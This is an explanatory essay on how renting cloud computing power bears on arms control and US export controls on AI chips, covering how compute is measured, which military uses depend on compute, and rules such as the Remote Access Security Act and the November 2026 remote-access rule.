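# Cloud Computing, Remote Access to Large-Scale Compute, and Arms Control

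## Cloud computing, computing power and arms control

Cloud computing is the rental of computing resources over a network. Customers pay to use machines that another company owns, houses and repairs, and can reach them from anywhere with a connection. In arms control, states agree to limit weapons, forces or military conduct, usually with some way of checking that the others comply. Cloud computing became relevant to arms control when computing power became part of military strength. A state, an army or a company can now use powerful chips in another country without importing them, but most rules on such chips treat them as goods that cross a border.

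### Machines, platforms and finished models

The usual definition of cloud computing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes on-demand network access to a shared pool of resources, such as servers, storage and applications, which a provider can allocate and release quickly and with little effort. Some of the features it lists matter a good deal for arms control. Customers can obtain computing resources without dealing with a person at the provider. The provider pools its machines among many customers and reassigns them as demand shifts, so customers generally do not know exactly where their work runs, though they may be able to choose a country or data centre. The provider knows how much each customer uses because it meters the service, and it usually bills by use.

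Mell and Grance sort cloud services by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networking and installs any software it likes, including the operating system, while the provider manages the hardware. With platform as a service, the customer brings its own application and the provider supplies everything the application runs on. With software as a service, the customer uses the provider's program through a web browser or an interface that lets one program call another.

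Most AI users have that last form of access. They send a question to a model and get an answer, without direct access to the chip or the model's internal numbers. A defence ministry that wants reports summarised can buy this kind of access. If it wants to train a model on its own radar data, it will probably rent machines, and the provider will then host software that the ministry chose and that the provider may never have seen.

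Mell and Grance include private clouds, which serve a single organisation and may be on its own premises, so "cloud" does not always mean a large commercial service. For an inspector, an army's private cloud inside its own base is more like an arsenal than a rental business.

### The parties to one rental

Up to six parties can take part in a rental of computing power. The chip maker designs and sells the processors, and the chip owner holds title to them. The data-centre operator runs the building with its power and cooling, and the cloud provider sells time on the machines. The customer signs the contract, and the end user uses the machines. One company often fills several of these roles. The big cloud providers, for example, build their own data centres, fill them with chips and rent out time on them.

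The sale, ownership, operation and use of AI chips can be split among companies in several countries. In a hypothetical case, a company in California sells 1,000 AI chips to a leasing firm in Luxembourg, which installs them in a data centre in Malaysia run by a Malaysian operator. A cloud provider in Singapore leases the machines and sells time on them. Its customer is a small software company, also in Singapore, whose parent is a drone manufacturer in China. The parent's engineers log in from Shenzhen to train a model that recognises vehicles.

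This arrangement involves six parties in five countries, and no chip enters China. Only data crosses the Chinese border, with training images going out and a finished model coming back. The United States has a legal claim over the chips, Malaysia over the building and Singapore over the contract. None of those governments necessarily knows who is using the chips.

American licensing has begun to separate these roles. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, eased sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The policy requires exporters to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is. The company that receives the chips must screen its own customers. Since 19 November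 2026, a further rule has required licences for chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Measuring compute

Specialists call computing power "compute". They use the word for both a rate, in operations per second, and the total number of operations a task uses, and confusing the two causes a lot of trouble.

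An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the work in an AI model. To train a model, software feeds it data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, slightly adjusts its internal numbers and repeats. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, and the chips need fast links between them. Inference is running the finished model. A single answer takes little compute, but a service with millions of users takes a great deal. *Cloud Computing and International Security*, by Mantellassi and Persi Paoli (2024) of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that training is well suited to renting, since an organisation can take on machines for the run and return them afterwards.

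Total computation is measured in FLOP, arithmetic operations on numbers that can have a fractional part. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip though no longer the newest, has a peak rate of about 990 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, and 30,000 would reach it in one day. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An official inspecting a crate of chips can work out their rate but not the total, which depends on how long they run.

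US export controls use a rate, called total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Chip makers by convention count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Datasheet speeds normally include that 2 already. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Without it, a chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as long would look twice as powerful.

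For the H100, NVIDIA's datasheet gives 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when enough of the numbers in a model are zero. The Bureau counts only dense calculations, without the shortcut, and the University of Tübingen, in *H100*, a page on the chips in its own cluster, confirms that the dense figures are half the advertised ones. The same sum at other bit lengths gives this:

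| Length of the numbers | Dense operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 67 | 4,288 |
| 16 bits | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 8 bits | 1,979 | 15,832 |

The Bureau takes the highest value, so the H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category of the control list. If the Bureau measured only 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for physical simulations, the H100 would fall below that threshold. A slower chip, with a TPP as low as 1,600, can also qualify if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough.

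TPP is a sensible way to sort goods because it is fixed when the chip is made and stays the same whoever buys it. For the same reason, regulators cannot use it to distinguish the drone engineers in Shenzhen from a hospital that rents the same machine an hour later.

### Export control, arms control and verification

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. One state can impose it alone. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports from the United States and, for items subject to US jurisdiction, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country. In the invented case, moving the chips from Malaysia to Thailand could need US permission, and so could selling them to a buyer within Malaysia.

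A state can also relax its controls on its own. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with immediate effect. Groups of states coordinate their control lists, but each government issues or refuses its own licences.

Arms control needs the consent of the states it limits. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. Neither could have achieved this through its own export controls. A government that controls exports usually intends to keep building what it withholds, whereas a party to an arms control agreement accepts limits on itself in return for limits on others.

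Mantellassi and Persi Paoli call export controls a tool in the arms control toolbox. That usage is reasonable, since many states use export licences to carry out their non-proliferation commitments. But it obscures the difference between controls a state has agreed to and controls imposed on it. That difference is large for computing power, because the main controls in force on AI chips are American, and China, their chief target, never agreed to them.

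Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The best-known standing example is nuclear safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency compares what a state declares about its nuclear material with evidence from the agency's own measurements, seals, cameras and inspections. This is to check that nobody is diverting the material to weapons.

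The UN Scientific Advisory Board writes in *Verification of Frontier AI* that verification serves to detect breaches, deter them, and let states that comply prove it. The board thinks compute is one of the most promising things to verify. Advanced AI requires it, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large installations are hard to hide. Unlike data or algorithms, chips cannot be copied, so states can count and withhold them. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. The board also notes that developers can get around checks that depend on tracing or locating chips by renting a data centre in another jurisdiction.

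### Where the cloud breaks the old tools

Mantellassi and Persi Paoli describe arms control as relying on territory, state control, physical inspection and limits on the movement of technology and information. But the cloud depends on moving data quickly between locations and across borders. They found that hardly anyone had tried to work out how to reconcile the two.

Mantellassi and Persi Paoli see two ways for controlled capabilities to spread through the cloud. The first is the transfer of controlled information, as when an engineer stores the design of a guidance system on a server that turns out to be abroad, or a foreign colleague opens the file. Export law has long covered technical data, but states still disagree on what counts as an export in the cloud and when one has taken place. The second is access to computing power. A state under sanctions or an arms embargo could train a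 military model on rented machines without smuggling in chips. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli report that experts have raised this danger, but they do not document a case.

Mantellassi and Persi Paoli argue that remote access removes the physical control point, where someone can stop a shipment. This is true at the customer's border but less true of the system as a whole, because the chips still sit in a building and have an owner. The provider can also cut off a customer at any time, which an exporter cannot do with a chip it has already sold. The market is also concentrated: Mantellassi and Persi Paoli report that the ten largest cloud providers came from three countries and that the top three providers had 65% of the world market. Private companies therefore hold a control point, subject to the law of whichever state has jurisdiction over them. They worry that governing AI this way would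 give still more power to the few, mostly rich, countries that host the most advanced machines.

Mantellassi and Persi Paoli see protecting the cloud as one of two tasks for arms control. Hospitals, banks and governments rely on it, so a successful attack could do damage far beyond its target. UN members already have 11 norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, and in 2021 a UN expert group singled out attacks on infrastructure that provides essential services to the public. They read these texts as covering the cloud, though none of the texts mentions it. Some in the industry want a norm specifically for cloud services. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli would also like states to agree on expectations about physical attacks, since armed forces increasingly share providers, and sometimes facilities, with civilians.

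The other task is to develop what they call "digital twins" of arms control tools, meaning new tools that do the job of old ones where the old ones fail, rather than the usual virtual copies of physical objects. The twin of an export licence, which governs who may receive an object, would govern who may use a machine and for what. They suggest licensing cloud providers that sell compute for AI training above some threshold, with a duty to report, and perhaps licensing the users too. They also point to a US proposal, then in preparation, to make IaaS providers identify foreign customers who train large models.

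The two tasks are in tension, because protection requires states to leave one another's data centres alone, while the new controls would require somebody to examine how those data centres are used. Companies commenting on the US proposal had already found it hard to see how a rule could, in practice, separate legitimate civilian use of a cloud service from use for national security purposes.

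## What military capability rented computing power can provide

A military case for controlling rented compute depends on three premises. The first is that more compute gets a state a significantly better weapon, or gets it a weapon significantly sooner. The second is that using a chip over a network helps as much as owning it. The third is that the state has no adequate substitute, such as its own slower machines, a provider somewhere else, or a way to do the job with less computation.

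The case for controlling rented compute depends on three claims, namely that remote use can replace possession, that the chip matters to a particular weapon, and that a rival could not manage without it. People tend to argue for one of these and take the others for granted. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives consistency as the core rationale for controls, since it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip while letting a rival use the same chip remotely. That is a good argument for the first claim, but it leaves the other two open, and whether they hold varies greatly from one military use to another. If controls on chips deny a rival little, extending them to rentals will not deny much more.

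### Simulating weapons

Weapons simulation codes calculate how materials compress, heat up and flow in small steps of space and time. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid gives more detail, but it creates eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, for sixteen times the computation.

Even so, states have built nuclear weapons with very little compute. The designers of the Hiroshima bomb had desk calculators and punched-card machines, and they did not test the complete weapon before its use. The United States held its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992, when a leading supercomputer, the Cray C90, had a peak speed of about 16 billion operations a second. A single H100 chip can do 67 trillion a second on the 64-bit numbers that physical simulation needs, over 4,000 times as many. Every type of warhead the United States now deploys therefore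 goes back to a design made on computers slower than one rented H100.

Expertise and test data are much harder to get than computing power. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They found that the computer codes used in design were approximations, and that designers needed test results and judgement learned on the job to know when to trust them. They argued that this skill could partly die out if design and testing stopped. The United States has data from more than 1,000 explosions and China from 45, but North Korea has only six to check its codes against, and renting chips would not add to them.

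Compute is more useful to a state that has plenty of nuclear test data but no longer tests. The United States uses simulation to judge whether ageing or modified warheads will still work. Its El Capitan supercomputer, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has a peak of about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations a second, equivalent on paper to about 42,000 H100s. *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (US National Academies, 2023) concluded that the weapons laboratories' needs would outgrow their planned machines, including El Capitan. But a state in this position owns its supercomputers and would be very unlikely to send a warhead's dimensions and materials to a foreign data centre, because those details are secret.

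It is harder to judge how much rented computing power would help with hypersonic vehicles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. The air around them gets hot enough to change chemically, and engineers have trouble predicting where smooth flow will turn turbulent, which sharply increases the heating. Wind tunnels reproduce these conditions only briefly or in part, and flight tests are expensive, so a good simulation saves money and time. *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (Ellen Nakashima and Gerry Shih, *Washington Post*, 2021) reported that a Chinese military research centre was using a supercomputer to model the heat and drag on such vehicles. The US Commerce Department put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on its trade blacklist the same week. The report is decent evidence that Chinese weapons engineers find large computers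 useful, but it doesn't show how many months or flight tests the computers save.

An aerodynamics institute could rent machines for this with less risk of exposure than a warhead laboratory, because the same codes are used to simulate civilian spacecraft returning to Earth. It would not necessarily want the newest AI chips. Nvidia's B300 does little more than 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, far fewer than the older H100, because AI work rarely needs that much precision. Ordinary processors can also run these simulations, and China makes its own. A control built around AI chips is therefore poorly suited to restricting weapons simulation.

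### Codebreaking by brute force

RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a published number. Anyone who finds them can read messages encrypted using that number or forge signatures that rely on it. According to Scientific American, the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers in 1991 as a challenge. Progress through the list is a public measure of what computing power can do against RSA.

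Two records fell in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit number RSA-260, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number, as he announced in Weis (2026), *RSA-896*. Both used GPUs, the class of processor to which most AI chips belong, and both had AI coding agents adapt existing software to run on them. Weis's GPUs were idle ones, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The table sets the two results beside the previous record, with figures from Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), from kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, and from Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

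| Number | Year | Processors | Computing time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 (829 bits) | 2020 | Ordinary | About 2,700 core-years | A few months |
| RSA-260 (862 bits) | 2026 | GPUs | About 4,900 GPU-days (13 GPU-years) | About two weeks |
| RSA-896 (896 bits) | 2026 | GPUs | About 30 GPU-years | Ten days |

These are modest quantities. Lu's run averaged about 350 GPUs and Weis's about 1,100. Lu put the equivalent cost at $414,000, or about $3.50 per GPU-hour. At that price, Weis's run would have cost a little over $900,000, which many companies could afford and an intelligence agency could afford easily. Neither Lu nor Weis needed a new mathematical attack. kjfriedo reports Lu's estimate that better engineering had cut the cost of the main stage about tenfold.

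Factoring is also easy to do on remote computers. The input is a published number, the output is two short ones, and nobody needs the answer instantly. An agency might still hesitate to let a foreign host see whose keys it was attacking. A state without GPUs could use ordinary machines, as the 2020 team did with tens of thousands of them around the world, but it would pay more and wait longer for the same result.

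None of this makes it practical to break the encryption in general use. By the standard formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number would take roughly 30 times the effort of RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit number, the usual size today, about 35 billion times. That is around a trillion GPU-years, or 100,000 years on ten million GPUs. The formula is crude over such a range, but no plausible correction would make the job feasible. Keys of 1,024 bits survive mainly in old systems, and Weis told Ivezic that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break them. Rented GPUs thus give a state access to old systems that its targets have not upgraded. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents have since found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, while keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure.

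### The dispute over AI and cryptography research

Compute can also help codebreakers indirectly, by running AI models that look for mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results from an early version of its Mythos model, neither of which affected a system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data.

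On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Their joint notice described no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

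The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a small team in close contact with the agency was to do any further work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every laboratory had complied. On 8 December the NSA objected to these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The request is therefore in dispute, though several journalists have reported it from their own sources.

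The laboratories replied on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The laboratories saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the US government's post-quantum standards, which cover newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

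Goldwasser's argument depends on whether a rival's researchers and models can find the same flaws. If they can, American restraint only deprives defenders of warning. The case for secrecy is stronger if they cannot, but the main concern is then theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. Chip controls would not prevent that, because a mathematical flaw can be described in a short document.

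What a thief could do with the flaw may still depend on compute. VandeHei writes that the laboratories have not cracked the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. The amount required is not public. If it is a thousand chips for a week, any state that learned of the flaw could rent them, but if it is the world's largest data centre for a year, only a handful of companies and governments could attempt it, and a provider could hardly overlook the customer.

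The target is also becoming less valuable. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they originally planned, and the NSA wants everyone else to move faster too. Eisele points out that anyone who saves an encrypted file today can read it if they get the key years later, so old messages remain a problem.

### Training frontier models

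Of the uses of computing power, training AI models most clearly depends on it. Renting the machines remotely is no handicap, since developers rarely handle them in person even when their own company owns them. Tan considers cloud compute more than sufficient for training frontier models (the most capable at a given time), and *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the cloud the primary platform for building them.

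The link between frontier models and military power is doubtful. Issues in Science and Technology makes the usual case that whoever leads in frontier AI shapes military capability, and that civilian advances feed directly into military ones. This is probably right over a decade, because general-purpose models write software, analyse documents and speed up research, all of which armed forces need. But the article names no weapon or operation that a rented training run made possible. Tan notes that the Pentagon uses the same chips for automated targeting projects, so the hardware suits that purpose, but this is not evidence that anyone has rented it for that.

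Scale matters here, because many military tasks call for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. Tan takes the case of a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and judges this enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That looks too reassuring. A Blackwell B200 does about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ dense 16-bit operations a second. If 2,300 of them ran at 40% of their peak for 100 days, the total would be

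2,300 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, are about that size, and better methods now produce a more capable model from the same amount. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is large but no longer a record, would take the same chips about 18 months. A fleet this small therefore could not keep up with the leading developers, but it could train a capable model from scratch. Training a military model to recognise vehicles or radar signals would need only a small fraction of the fleet's time.

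A military that cannot rent chips can still download a model whose developer has published the weights, the internal numbers that training produces, and fine-tune it on computers in its own country. A Chinese developer can also use domestic chips, as the Chinese government has been pressing its technology companies to do. These options are poor substitutes for rented chips when the goal is to build the best model in the world, but they are usually good enough to produce a competent model for sorting drone footage.

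### Running agents for cyber operations

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to try next. In a cyber operation, it might search a target's software for flaws and write code to exploit them. Agents use compute for inference, so the amount needed depends on how many run and for how long.

A thousand H100s, slightly fewer than the average number of GPUs in Weis's factoring run, could run roughly 10,000 agents at once. Producing one token, a fragment of a word, takes about two operations for each internal number the model uses, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations for a model with 100 billion of them. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed, which is realistic for this work, would produce about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten agents at 50 tokens a second each. Reading long files would add to the computation and a larger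 model would multiply it, but the total would stay far below that of a frontier training run.

Governments and companies take the danger of AI-powered cyberattacks seriously. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that such attacks were months rather than years away. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, wrote in August that AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible. Some signatories sell cyber defence and could benefit from the alarm, but they also sell the models and the compute, and have no obvious interest in frightening people away from those.

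Of the five uses, cyberattack is the least hampered by distance from the computer. The attacker already works over a network, and a rented machine in a third country helps to hide where the attack comes from. But compute may be the wrong thing to withhold, because a capable model is scarcer than the chips needed to run it. OpenAI acted on this in September 2026, when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An attacker who has obtained a good model can run it on a modest number of its own chips, or on machines it has broken into. Taking away rented compute would reduce the number of agents the attacker could run, which matters much more to a state that wants to probe thousands of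 networks at once than to one with a single target.

### Intelligence, targeting and weapons that must work alone

Intelligence agencies collect more images, intercepted calls and radar tracks than their analysts can review. AI models can sort this material, identify vehicles in photographs and propose targets. Tan includes intelligence analysis among the uses that the cloud can serve, but says autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need local chips.

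Remote computing suits some military tasks better than others, partly because of delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a tenth of a second. That doesn't matter to an analyst comparing this week's satellite pictures with last week's, but a missile at five times the speed of sound moves about 150 metres in that time. Losing the connection is the more serious danger, because an enemy can jam a radio link or cut a cable. A drone that has to find its target under jamming must carry its own processor, though that processor only has to run a small, already trained model.

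Someone still had to train the model on that processor using a large computer. An army can do the training on rented machines in another country, then download the model as a file and copy it to every drone it owns. This makes the division between cloud uses and battlefield uses less clear, and it limits what a provider can achieve by cutting a customer off. A cutoff immediately stops any intelligence analysis the army runs on a foreign cloud, but an army that used the cloud only for training keeps every model it has downloaded and loses the means to improve them.

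Secrecy rules out some uses that are technically easy. To get help with targeting, a military has to hand over its target list and imagery that reveals what its satellites can see. Tan observes that cloud providers are able to monitor their customers' work, though they generally say they do not, and American law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from US providers. He thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries. A military would worry more than a commercial developer. It can compromise with what Mantellassi and Persi Paoli call a hybrid cloud, in which an organisation keeps sensitive data on private machines and sends the rest to a public provider. For example, it could send commercial satellite pictures of a harbour to the rented machines and keep the target list on its own machines.

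Armed forces buy large amounts of commercial cloud services, mostly from companies in their own country or an allied one. There is no public evidence that a state has done its secret targeting on a rival's cloud. The table therefore rates remote use by a state that has reason to distrust the host.

| Capability | Dependence on compute | Suitability for remote use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
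| Designing a first nuclear weapon | Low; expertise and materials matter more | Poor; the input reveals the design | Strong, from the historical record |
| Maintaining tested warheads without new tests | High | Poor, for the same reason | Strong, mostly American |
| Designing hypersonic vehicles | Moderate, alongside wind tunnels and flight tests | Fair | Moderate; the time saved is unknown |
| Factoring RSA keys | High; 1,024 bits within reach, 2,048 far out of reach | Good | Strong, from public results |
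| Exploiting cryptographic flaws found by AI | Unknown | Probably good | Weak in public; the findings are secret |
| Training frontier AI models | Very high | Good | Strong on compute, weaker on military gain |
| Running cyber agents | Moderate; rises with the number of agents | Very good | Moderate on the threat, weak on the compute needed |
| Intelligence analysis and target selection | Moderate | Good for open data, poor for secrets | Moderate |
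| Autonomous weapons under jamming | Moderate to train, low to run | Good for training, unusable in combat | Strong on the need for onboard chips, weak on rented training |

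## Whether renting computing power counts as an export

A government that wants to keep rented compute from a foreign military needs a law that covers renting, and for many years US export law did not. The law regulates what people do with items, such as shipping a chip or emailing its design, and a customer who rents a chip never receives one. In November 2026 the United States began regulating the supply of chips to data centres that rent to certain customers, without changing the legal meaning of "export". A bill in Congress would go further and regulate the customer's access.

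### What the law calls an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security writes under the Export Control Reform Act, apply to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within a foreign country. It can happen without the item moving.

An item can be a physical good, software or technology, which here means the information people need to make or use a good. An engineer who emails controlled chip designs from California to Shenzhen has exported technology. A company that shows the designs to a Chinese engineer in its California office has also exported technology, because the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. Export law therefore covers things that have no physical form. Rental fell outside it because the provider gives the customer no item.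 The drone engineers in the hypothetical case from the first section send images and instructions to a chip in Malaysia and get back a trained model. They never hold the chip, and using it does not teach them how to make one.

The Bureau took this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), the Bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. It treated software similarly. A company could let people abroad use a program on its American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Letting them download the program counted as an export.

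The regulations already had an exception for weapons. They forbid Americans to give knowing support, without a licence, to foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, or to the military intelligence services of certain countries, even when no controlled item changes hands. In a policy statement of May 2025, the Bureau warned that chip suppliers and cloud providers could need licences if they knew that a company from China or another arms-embargoed country would use the machines to train a model for such purposes. Because the rule depended on the provider's knowledge, a company that rented 5,000 chips to a Chinese software firm without asking how they would be used was probably safe, unless the circumstances made a weapons use obvious.

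### One gap abroad and another at home

People often speak of a single "cloud loophole", but there are two gaps, and they need different legal remedies.

In the first case, a chip goes from its maker to a data centre in a third country, such as Malaysia, and a Chinese company rents its computing power remotely. The United States can regulate the chip's export, or its re-export from Taiwan. It can refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that the data centre turns away certain customers. Until November 2026 it had no general rule that did this.

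The second gap involves chips that stay in the United States. If an American cloud provider installs a chip in Virginia and a customer logs in from Shenzhen, nobody has exported the chip or transferred it within a foreign country. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has quietly let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware on American soil, and that it also did so under President Biden.

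The Bureau's authority depends on exports, so in this respect it has less legal control over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Malaysia. This is strange, because the United States has far more practical power over the data centre in Virginia, where it can inspect the building, demand the provider's records and prosecute its managers.

Export controls could also apply to the finished model, because when a customer trains a model in Virginia and downloads it in Shenzhen, the file does leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled some such files by adding the unpublished weights of certain advanced models to the control list. The November 2026 rule removed that entry. Even the original version would have covered only the most advanced models, which are far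 more capable than an army needs to recognise vehicles from the air.

### From the buyer's address to its parent company

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered both the chips and their use in supercomputers (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A control based only on where a chip is going is easy to avoid, since a Chinese company can buy it through a subsidiary in Singapore. In November 2023 the Bureau therefore began requiring licences for buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, its list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

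The AI Diffusion Rule then unintentionally put the headquarters requirement in doubt. The outgoing Biden administration published the rule in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the rule also moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters then had to work out whether the headquarters requirement still applied, since it predated the rule but was now part of it.

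Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the announcement had let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. He said they had been doing so, "very likely at scale", according to *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, a Reuters report in The Standard. That is an informed guess, and the report gives no sales figures to support it.

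On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance that the requirement had applied since 2023 and still did. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) notes that it covers every destination outside the United States. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had, nor did it bar anyone from servicing those chips. It dealt only with companies that acquire chips, so a Singapore subsidiary that could not buy a thousand Blackwells could still rent them from a local data centre.

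### The Remote Access Security Act

The most direct way to close both gaps is to add remote access to the list of acts the government can control. The Remote Access Security Act would do this by amending the Export Control Reform Act. The text that went before the House of Representatives, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce decides that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

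The rest of the bill mostly adds "remote access" to the existing law beside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Because items in the United States are under US jurisdiction, the government could require a licence for remote access to a chip in Virginia as easily as to one in Malaysia. The penalties would cover both those who gain access unlawfully and those who provide it.

The bill would let the Commerce Department restrict rentals but would not itself prohibit any. The department would decide which chips, countries and quantities to control, after informing two congressional committees. In the House debate, Michael Baumgartner, one of the bill's sponsors, said it was aimed at users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and at uses such as automated cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The text names none of those countries or uses, so a future secretary could apply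 it to others or not apply it at all.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Critics say the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Providers could get around a narrow definition by relabeling what they sell. If a law covered only the rental of raw machines, for example, a provider could sell the same customer a "managed training service", in which the provider's staff start the customer's program on the same chips. A company that leased a whole building of servers might not count as a cloud customer. The House wording is safer in this respect because it mentions the cloud only as an example of a network connection.

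The Senate does not appear to have passed either version. An earlier bill of the same name passed the House in September 2024 and lapsed when that Congress ended. This one will lapse too unless it becomes law by 3 January 2027.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau issued its rule without waiting for Congress. The rule is an end-use control, so whether a chip needs a licence depends on how it will be used. Wiley Rein describe it as narrowing the Bureau's 2009 position without wholly overturning it. Renting out a chip is still not an export, but sending one to a data centre that will rent it to a customer the rule covers now requires a licence.

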